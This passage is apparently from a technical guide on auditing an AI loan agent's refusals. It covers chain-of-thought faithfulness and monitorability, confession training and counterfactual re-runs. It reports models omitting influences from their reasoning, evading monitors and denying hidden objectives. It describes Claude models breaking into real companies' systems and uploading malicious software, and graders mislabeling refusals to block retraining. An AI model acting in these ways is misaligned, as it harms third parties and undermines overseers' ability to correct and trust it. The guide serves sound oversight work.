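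The evidence on narrowing is harder to interpret. Bou and colleagues measure the remaining range by the logarithm of its volume, which for Llama-3.2-1B was −196 after one round and −897 after five. Yet the share of pairs ranked correctly hardly changed, from 76.0% to 75.2%. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same result whether the same data arrives all at once or in batches, so a gap in volume this large must come from different amounts of data or from the method's approximations. A narrower range is also not necessarily closer to the truth.

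Bou and colleagues found better evidence that the later rounds helped by retraining the original model with the inferred rewards. With the reward from the first batch, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later batches, its replies were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the real classifier. Training a system to pursue an objective inferred from too little behaviour can evidently go badly wrong.

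An auditor could also use the remaining uncertainty to identify cases where the inferred objective isn't reliable. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to prompts, uncertainty about the reward distinguished the affected replies from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, on the same scale as the last column of the table. The toxicity classifier alone scored less than 0.6.

The method could not yet resolve the dispute over 4417. It needs many pairs of replies and a version of the model from before the relevant training. Bou and colleagues tested it only on single short replies, not on agents that act over many steps. The method also recovers what training encouraged across thousands of prompts, which is closer to a trained disposition than to the operative goal at 10:42.

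The family of objectives also can't represent a false belief. Bou and colleagues suggest that if the range widens after new data, the assumptions may be wrong. But cases that went unreferred because of a false belief would fit H2 perfectly, so they could narrow the range around the wrong answer without triggering this warning.

### Measuring whether there is a goal at all

The agent may also have had no particular goal and declined some doubtful applications more or less at random. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, for how much a supposed goal helps predict an agent's choices. For each level of success at that goal, the method constructs the most random behaviour that would achieve that level. It then selects the behaviour that best predicts the agent's actual choices and measures how much better it predicts them than chance does.

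The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction an 80% chance, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a 50% chance yields ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

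The loan agent's choice can be treated the same way if declining a doubtful application clears it before the deadline and referring it doesn't. An agent that declines 80% of these applications scores 0.19 for clearing the queue. An agent that declines only 20% gets the same score, because the measure treats consistently avoiding an outcome and consistently pursuing it as equally goal-directed. The paper notes that avoidance could get a negative score instead. Even then, an agent that declined 80% because it thought the desk was closed would score the same as one that was rushing. A high score is evidence that the agent's choices were related to clearing the queue, but it doesn't show that clearing the queue was the reason for them.

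The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the goal area, the best policy's score fell, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, almost any loan agent would clear the queue in time on a quiet morning, so this agent's success would be very weak evidence that it was trying to.

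A low score does not show that the agent had no goal, because the auditor may have measured the wrong outcome, such as the length of the queue when the agent was avoiding a slow referral tool. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about coarse goals also applies here. "Clear the queue" and "clear the queue before the deadline" may fit the same log equally well, although a lender would fix them differently.

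The auditor also cannot calculate the score from a log alone, because the method in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* requires trying other policies in the same environment. For the lender, that would require a realistic simulation of its loan desk. The paper's experiments used only small grids.

A low score might also mean that the agent was trying and failing. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first tests what an agent can do in controlled conditions, then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. If the loan agent reliably refers applications in simple tests, its failure to refer the borderline cases is less likely to be due to a lack of ability.

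### What the necessary assumptions cost

People constantly judge what others want, and often agree, despite these impossibility results. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will let an observer infer the rest. This seems a fair reply in practice, since an auditor has no reason to consider every mathematically possible reward. The loan agent's instructions and circumstances already suggest a short list of plausible goals.

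But the assumptions affect the finding, and the actions in the log can't confirm them. If the auditor assumes that the agent was competent and correctly informed, H3 is ruled out and H2 goes back to 0.88. That assumption is wrong whenever a tool has given the agent false information, and a false belief also mattered in the Hugging Face incident. If the auditor assumes that the agent was pursuing one of the goals on the list, the probabilities add up to 1 even when the true goal isn't on it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that a wrong model of someone's goals can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

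Assumptions from everyday life are also weaker for AI systems. If a bank clerk stopped referring doubtful cases at five to eleven, a manager could reasonably suspect that the clerk was in a hurry, because people get tired and want their breaks. Nobody has such experience of what makes this agent rush, or whether it rushes at all. The auditor could replace some of these assumptions with evidence by testing the agent's competence and checking what the desk's software told it. For the rest, the auditor should report how the probability of H2 changes when each assumption changes. An applicant's lawyer could then argue that H3 deserves a higher starting probability, and the lender would have to answer with evidence about the referral desk.

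## Reading the system's written reasoning

The action log could not show whether the agent was rushing (H2) or thought the referral desk was closed (H3), but the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, might. If the lender saved it, the auditor can see what plan the agent described, what it took to be true and which options it rejected, with a timestamp for each.

Suppose the record contains this invented passage, written 12 seconds before the refusal:

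> *10:41:48* Next is 4417. Income is only partly verified and there are two late payments, so it's borderline. The guidance is to refer it. A referral won't come back before 11:00 and there are 38 waiting. I'll decline it and move on.

The word "borderline" is evidence against H1, under which the agent rated 4417 a clear bad risk. The agent also treated referral as slow but possible, which is hard to reconcile with H3. It rejected referral because of the deadline, as H2 predicts.

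The passage could still mislead the auditor. The agent might have declined 4417 at any hour and mentioned the deadline only in passing. It might have been repeating its earlier refusals, which were still in its context, without saying so. If the passage came from a provider's summary, the summary might have left out other reasons. And if the auditor found the passage by searching for "11:00", the search could have missed fifty similar refusals in the same file that never mention the time.

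Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the action, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a particular property of the behaviour, such as cheating. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model that receives a clue that the answer to a hard problem is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2, later writes that it wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The dream is false, so the reasoning is unfaithful in the strict sense, but nobody who read it would think the model had solved the original problem.

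A monitor that only has to notice a missed referral can use the system's written reasoning even if it is unfaithful, but the auditor of 4417 needs that reasoning to be faithful about whether the deadline made the difference.

### When the reasoning omits the cause

The best-known test of faithfulness is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models rely on hints more, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers the hints led them to, according to Exame's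 *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted almost nothing about it. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

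| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Young left out the sixth kind, which reordered the options, because it changed few answers and added no text for a judge to look for.

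The top row is the most worrying for the loan case. An agent that has already declined three borderline applications that hour can see its own earlier answers, and models seldom acknowledged that kind of influence. They more often acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule. An hourly deadline is an ordinary instruction, so the agent may have been unlikely to mention it.

These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the original. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed. Young also scored the same reasoning a second way, by searching for telltale phrases and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, this method found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, compared with 53.9% when Claude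 Sonnet 4 was the judge. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor. The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of each text, and one model's median reasoning was several times that long.

The saved reasoning must be the chain of thought itself, not a note the agent attached to its decision. In a rough keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93.0% and zero. Young reads this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one of four answers, so the models had little reason to add anything else.

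### What silence is worth

Disclosure rates affect how much the auditor can infer from a missing remark. Suppose the auditor has ruled out H1 and gives H2 and H3 a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose also an agent under H3 would cite the deadline as a reason 5% of the time anyway. The table shows how the probability of H2 after reading the passage depends on the chance that a rushing agent would write down its reason.

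| Chance that a rushing agent cites the deadline | If it cites the deadline | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

A passage that cites the deadline is strong evidence for H2 in every row. The absence of such a passage is strong evidence against H2 only if the model nearly always discloses its reasons. At the lowest disclosure rate, a chain of thought that discusses only income lowers the probability of H2 from 0.50 to just 0.40. A lender could not clear its agent by pointing out that the agent never wrote about the queue.

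The percentages come from exam questions, so they can't be assumed to apply to loan work. The auditor could change this agent's circumstances and measure how often its reasoning mentions the change.

Hint tests also have critics, who point out that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava, in a July 2026 paper, applied other measures of faithfulness to explanations that had failed because they didn't mention the hint. For some models, more than half of those explanations were faithful by the other measures. Newer models may also ignore hints. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 used them much less than earlier models did, which made the tests less informative. But *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that such tests have stopped working.

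Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary questions, including pairs where the correct answers can't both be yes. A model that answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, is very unlikely to have reached both answers through those arguments. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

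### Tasks that can't be done silently

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect written reasoning to reveal more when the task is hard. Most current language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Results from a later layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes something and then reads it. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the written text, which serves as the model's memory. On easier tasks the model may still write out its reasoning, but it doesn't need to, and training could remove the habit.

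METR tested this by making the clues harder. It chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all of ten attempts, then supplied one of 131 clues that gave away the answer once solved. It asked the model to solve each clue without writing any reasoning, and classed the clue as requiring reasoning if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had solved it.

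They also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues simple enough to use without written reasoning. But at a 3.8% false-positive rate, about four in five flags would be false if only one run in 100 used a clue.

Two features of the experiment made detection easier. Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues, so METR used a prompt it calls rather unnatural to make models rely on them, which may also have made them write about the clues more. The reader could also look for a conspicuous sign, because when a model gives the right answer to a problem it can't solve, the solution is missing from its written reasoning.

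The reasoning for application 4417 has no such hole. Declining a loan takes no long calculation, and a model could decline one because it was late in the hour without mentioning the time. If the agent had planned its whole morning around the deadline, choosing which of 38 applications to drop, it would probably have needed to write some of that down. The auditor should therefore look for evidence of H2 in the passages where the agent plans its work, as well as in the few lines before the refusal.

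Korbak and colleagues warn that even when a model has to reason in writing to complete a task, it could write down the harmless steps and leave out the incriminating ones. They also list ways developers could unintentionally make the reasoning less informative. For example, if a developer rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable-looking reasoning while taking the same actions. An auditor should ask the provider whether it trained the model on the content of its reasoning, because such training would make a clean transcript less reassuring.

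### Measuring monitorability, and a decline

OpenAI has a set of tests for monitorability, which Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

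- The researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
- The model solves a problem that has few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- The model's output has a property that the researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

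The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the negative ones.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. Monitors that saw only actions did better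 with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers in some tests more often cited what had influenced them.

OpenAI added a patient's opinion to a set of health questions and found that it shifted Astra's answers overall. Even when Astra's written reasoning was long, it gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. A loan agent could similarly decline more applications late in the hour while giving a sensible financial reason for each, and an auditor could not detect the pattern from any single transcript.

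Astra also had more control over its written reasoning. It followed users' instructions about the style or content of that reasoning in 60.9% of texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and other OpenAI tests suggested that it broke safety rules less often than Sol. A lender that switched from Sol to Astra might therefore get an agent that breaks fewer safety rules but leaves a less informative record of its reasoning.

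The decline in monitorability will probably continue. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports an OpenAI team's work on two rough indicators: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning. Better initial training and some architecture changes raised the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could raise the second. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view by testing models before release (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

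Outside experts also worry about architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more processing before writing anything. The experts mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

Reading a system's reasoning can make a reader worse at spotting violations. Exame describes an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations that GPT-6 Astra committed in a simulation. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning. The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, which runs against the general pattern in OpenAI's own tests. AISI noted that models from one family may share blind spots.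 *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a Science News article, covers research pointing to the same danger. A plausible reason next to a suspicious action can persuade a reader to stop looking, so the auditor should study the actions before reading the explanation.

### Asking the system afterwards

The auditor could also ask the agent why it declined 4417. The reply would be new text, generated in September from whatever the auditor put in the context. If the auditor supplies the June transcript, the model's answer is an interpretation of it, much like any other reader's. Without it, the model has no record of the event, since normal use doesn't change its weights.

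Asking for an explanation one second after the refusal, in the same run, is only a partial improvement. The model can then refer to its recent reasoning, but it still produces the explanation in a separate computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this computation may not use the information that drove the decision. The model could construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

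People can also be wrong about why they chose something. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts a 1977 study in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they preferred one item to another. The participants were not lying, but the plausible reasons they gave had not determined their choice.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. After the models answered, the researchers revealed the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. A thoughtful apology from the loan agent would therefore be poor evidence that it had identified the cause.

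Leading questions make an agent's answers even less reliable. Models tend to agree with the people they talk to, so an agent may answer yes to "Were you in a hurry?" whatever happened in June. A quick check is to ask the opposite question in a fresh session. If the agent also agrees that it was only assessing risk, the auditor can discard both answers.

### Training models to admit misconduct

Some researchers have tried to make self-reports more reliable through training. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a second one to keep secret. In one case, it had to book flights for a conference but secretly use only American Airlines, at much greater cost. When they asked the model afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, it always denied having one.

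They then trained the model on 770 short examples in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and admitted any error when asked. None of the examples involved hidden objectives, but the trained model admitted to having a hidden objective in almost every run where it had one, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the other runs. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the hidden objectives, depending on the task.

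In the experiment, the model disclosed a hidden objective that its instructions had assigned, whether or not it had carried the objective out. If nobody told the loan agent to put speed first, there is no instruction to disclose, and the experiment doesn't show that the model could identify a goal that arose during the run and guided its actions. The training also produces a different model from the one that declined 4417.

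OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that adds a second output, called a "confession", after the main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it.

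OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model had a 4.4% probability of breaking an instruction and then failing to confess. If that is a share of all responses, the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, such as 8.8% if the model broke instructions half the time. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and reports that almost all of the failures to confess came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

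In a confession, the loan agent might write that it should have referred 4417 and didn't. This would count against H1, but an agent that was rushing and an agent that thought the desk was closed could both honestly write it. The confession covers whether the agent complied, while the chain of thought may show how it made its choice. An agent with a false belief is also the kind of confused system whose confessions OpenAI found least reliable.

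Asking for a prediction may be more useful than asking for a reason, because a re-run can prove a prediction wrong but not a reason. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to state how they would behave in different circumstances. As the models' behaviour drifted during training, their predictions matched the new behaviour better than the fixed answers they were learning from. The auditor could ask the agent whether it would have referred 4417 if the queue had been empty, then re-run the agent with an empty queue to check the answer.

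### A procedure for reading transcripts

The auditor should decide what to read before searching for anything. A random sample of refusals, referrals and approvals from early and late in the hour lets the auditor compare how the agent reasoned with and without time pressure. If 60 randomly chosen refusals contain no mention of the deadline, up to about 5% of all refusals could still mention it, at the usual 95% confidence level. The passage about 4417 also belongs in the file, labelled as deliberately selected.

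Two people should then code the sample independently, without knowing which explanation the lender or the applicant prefers. They need written definitions that distinguish, for example, "mentions the deadline" from "rejects referral because of the deadline". Young's two scoring methods gave different results largely because they treated such a distinction differently. If an AI system does some of the reading, as in the Hugging Face inquiry, it should come from a different developer than the agent's model.

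Simple agreement between the readers can look better than it is. Suppose each of them marks 20 of 100 refusals as caused by the deadline, and they choose 12 of the same ones. They also agree on 72 refusals that neither marked, which makes 84% agreement. But two people marking 20 at random would agree 68% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

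A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Young cites a kappa of 0.06 between automatic methods for the professor hint. With a kappa that low, the auditor should rewrite the definitions and have the sample coded again before reporting any percentage.

Each reader should first go through the actions alone and write down a provisional explanation, then open the reasoning. After that, they can check its claims against other records:

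| What the agent wrote | What to check | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "38 waiting" | The result of its last queue check | A different number, or no check at all |
| "Borderline" | Its treatment of similar applications earlier in the hour | It declined those without referral too |
| "A referral won't come back before 11:00" | The desk's response times that morning | Replies usually arrived within five minutes |
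| "Decline and move on" | The time until it opened the next application | A long pause, or further work on 4417 |

A mismatch doesn't prove that the agent misstated its reason. A message from the day before might have led it to believe that referrals were slow. In that case, the auditor would have found a mistaken belief that none of the original hypotheses included.

The readers should also search for passages that count against their preferred explanation. For H2, these include passages about applications that the agent referred at 10:55 after noting the deadline, and about borderline ones that it declined at 10:05 when the queue was short. For H3, they include any remark in which the agent treats the desk as open after the false status message. The report should list the search terms and give the number of contrary passages next to the number that support the finding.

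Some text will stay unclear. "Move on" could express hurry, or it could be a phrase the agent writes after every application. Counting how often it appears across the sample would show which. Where the reasoning is empty, cut short or too abbreviated to interpret, the readers should record that and not guess the missing step. If one reader takes "ref n/a, decline" to mean "referral not available", which supports H3, and the other takes it to mean "referral not applicable", which supports H1, the auditor should quote the line and report both readings.

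## Re-running the system to test an explanation

In the passage about 4417, the agent gives the deadline as its reason for declining. The auditor can test that claim by putting the same model back in the same situation without the deadline and counting how often it still declines. This is a counterfactual re-run, and it works as follows:

1. Restore the model version, its settings, the exact context and the tools as they were just before the disputed choice.
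2. Run the agent from that point many times with nothing changed. The share of runs in which it makes the disputed choice is the baseline.
3. Change one element that the rival explanations treat differently.
4. Run the agent the same number of times again and compare the two shares.

Re-running the system requires access to the model, which the auditor won't have if the provider has retired it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved, so they could not re-run the system.

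The auditor should also start the re-run after the agent opened 4417 but before it wrote anything about it. If the restored context already contains "I'll decline it and move on", nearly every run will end in a refusal, whatever else the auditor changes.

The agent must not reach the lender's live systems, because they would return today's queue and desk status, and the agent might decline a real applicant. The auditor should instead play back the tool results recorded on 3 June. If the agent makes a call it didn't make in the original run, someone has to invent a plausible reply.

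### Why an exact replay can fail

Running the agent once may not reproduce the June refusal word for word, because a language model normally picks each token at random, favoring the more probable ones. When the sampling setting called temperature is zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same context should produce the same text.

In practice, re-running a system on the same input often doesn't reproduce the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which engineers gave an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

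The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The numbers the loan agent's model computed at 10:42 therefore depended slightly on how busy the provider was. If two tokens were almost equally likely, this small difference could change which one the model picked and everything it wrote afterwards.

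Engineers can remove this effect. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, later cut the extra time to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of the batch instead and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the Thinking Machines approach.

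Providers still have reasons not to do this routinely. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output slowed the whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%. *Vosti* (2026) explains that, besides consistent arithmetic, repeatability requires the software that schedules requests and stores partial results to supply the same inputs every time, and that a change of hardware or software version can also alter the output.

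If the provider didn't use such a system in June, switching one on in September would give the auditor the same answer on every run, but that answer might differ from the one the agent gave in June.

Even an exact match would suggest only that the record was complete. It wouldn't show why the agent declined. H2 is a claim about what the agent would have done without the deadline. Because the agent chooses partly at random, testing H2 means estimating how often it would have declined. The auditor therefore needs many runs at the temperature the lender used, so that the results can vary.

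A repeatable system lets someone else check those runs. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that it doesn't fix the rounding. If the rounding were fixed too, the auditor could give the lender a list of seeds, and the lender's expert could reproduce every run.

### The loan case with 100 runs per condition

Suppose the auditor runs the agent 100 times in each of three conditions, with these invented results:

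| Condition | Runs that skipped referral | Drop from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 78 | |
| Hourly deadline removed | 24 | 54 points (42 to 66) |
| Desk status changed to "open" | 75 | 3 points (−9 to 15) |

H2 predicts a large drop when the deadline is removed, H3 predicts a large drop when the agent learns that the desk is open, and H1 predicts neither. The results clearly favour H2.

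For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ from *n* runs each, the interval is their difference plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*). For the deadline, that is 0.54 ± 0.12. The interval for the desk includes both zero and a difference of 15 points, so a false belief about the desk could still have mattered in some runs. Narrowing that interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 550 runs per condition.

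The third row counts against H3 only if the agent took in the new status. If its reasoning still calls the desk closed, perhaps because an older message remained in its context, the edit has failed and the 75 is uninformative. The auditor should also choose the edits before running anything, because someone who tries 20 irrelevant edits can expect about one to produce a "significant" difference by chance.

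Two more conditions would help. In one, the auditor rewords a sentence unrelated to the dispute, to see how much any edit changes the rate. In the other, the auditor both removes the deadline and opens the desk. If most of the 24 remaining skips then disappear, the desk did matter, but only when the agent had no deadline.

### What the re-runs show about 10:42

The results show what this model tends to do from this context, but the refusal on 3 June was a single run. The agent referred 4417 in 22 of the baseline runs, which included the deadline, and skipped referral in 24 of the runs without it, so the deadline didn't make the refusal inevitable and wasn't always necessary for it.

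The auditor can still put limits on the probability that the deadline made the difference. If the same 100 sets of random choices were used with and without the deadline, at most 24 of the 78 sets that led to a skip with it could also lead to a skip without it. In at least 54 of the 78, or 69%, the agent would therefore have referred the application had there been no deadline. The share can't exceed 97%, because only 76 runs without the deadline ended in a referral. If the original refusal was typical, the probability that the deadline made the difference is between 69% and 97%, before allowing for sampling error.

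Removing the deadline also removes an instruction, so the drop doesn't prove that the agent was trying to get the queue cleared. A test closer to Ward and colleagues' definition of intention would keep the deadline but tell the agent that another team will finish the queue by 11:00 whatever it does. If it then refers 4417, clearing the queue was part of its aim. Neither test can show how the agent came to put speed before referral.

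### Re-runs of real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during computer-security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company when it found a real one with almost the same name. It downloaded the real company's user records and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it called the website real but treated it as part of the exercise. Anthropic re-ran the model with various clues added to the record:

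| Clue added | Runs in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made no clear difference. Reading the model's reasoning would have revealed much less, because the model questioned its permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. However, the banner and the note are also prohibitions, so part of the drop may have come from the model obeying a new order rather than correcting a mistaken belief about the old one.

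In another incident, a re-run gave evidence against the model's own explanation. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted this belief as the reason for the upload. Anthropic then re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs both before and after the change.

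Mythos 5 abandoned that route only when the record included an explicit statement that the host was on the live internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. Its belief about the host evidently had some influence, since it stopped when it was certain, but it was willing to act while it had doubts. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was what they wrote.

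A third incident involved an internal research model that stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic re-ran it from that moment for up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs, so the original ending was unusual and is weak evidence that the model respects limits. The real name did matter, because the model never stopped when the name was fictitious. An auditor who finds that a disputed choice rarely recurs should consider that the original run may have been unusual, and also check whether the restored context is missing something.

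Anthropic also inserted sentences into this model's reasoning. The model stopped in every run after a sentence saying the situation was real, in no runs after one saying it was simulated, and in 14% of runs after a neutral sentence. The last result suggests that the insertion alone may have some effect.

These re-runs began partway through the incidents, so the models' earlier actions were still in their contexts and may have made them more likely to continue. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The loan agent's context at 10:42 also contains its earlier hurried refusals. Some of the 24 skips without a deadline could be the agent repeating its earlier behavior. If so, the 54-point drop understates the deadline's influence.

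Anthropic also tried other models on the same records. In re-runs from the point where Opus 4.7 found the real company, Opus 4.7 held back on its next turn about 17% of the time, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so about 82% of the time. A lender that tested only its current model could easily conclude that the old one had behaved well.

### Changing one sentence

Researchers who build the situation themselves can vary it more freely. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, investigated why Claude models sometimes gave wrong labels when grading other AI systems. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance, on ethical grounds. The grading model had to label whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always "non-compliant".

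The researchers kept the transcripts fixed, changed one sentence about what would happen to the labels, and called each grading model 90 times per condition. When the prompt said that "non-compliant" examples would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The rate was 27.8% without the sentence and 16.7% when the prompt said that "compliant" examples would be the ones discouraged. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. A careless or confused grader would have made about the same number of mistakes each time.

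One edit may not be enough to test an explanation. In a related variant, Lynch and colleagues restored the original consequence but defined "non-compliant" more strictly, so that it clearly included ethical refusals. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, while the share of replies with no valid label rose to 75.6%, mostly because the model refused to give one. The high rate of wrong labels depended on both an unwelcome consequence and a loose definition. Someone who had changed only the definition might have concluded that the model had misread its instructions.

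The limit on reasoning also affected the results. Some of Opus 4.8's calls were cut off before it reached a label, and its measured rate was 50.0% until the researchers gave it more room to reason. An auditor should therefore re-run the system with the lender's own limits. Nor can we apply the percentages to ordinary grading work, because the researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

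### When the model recognises a test

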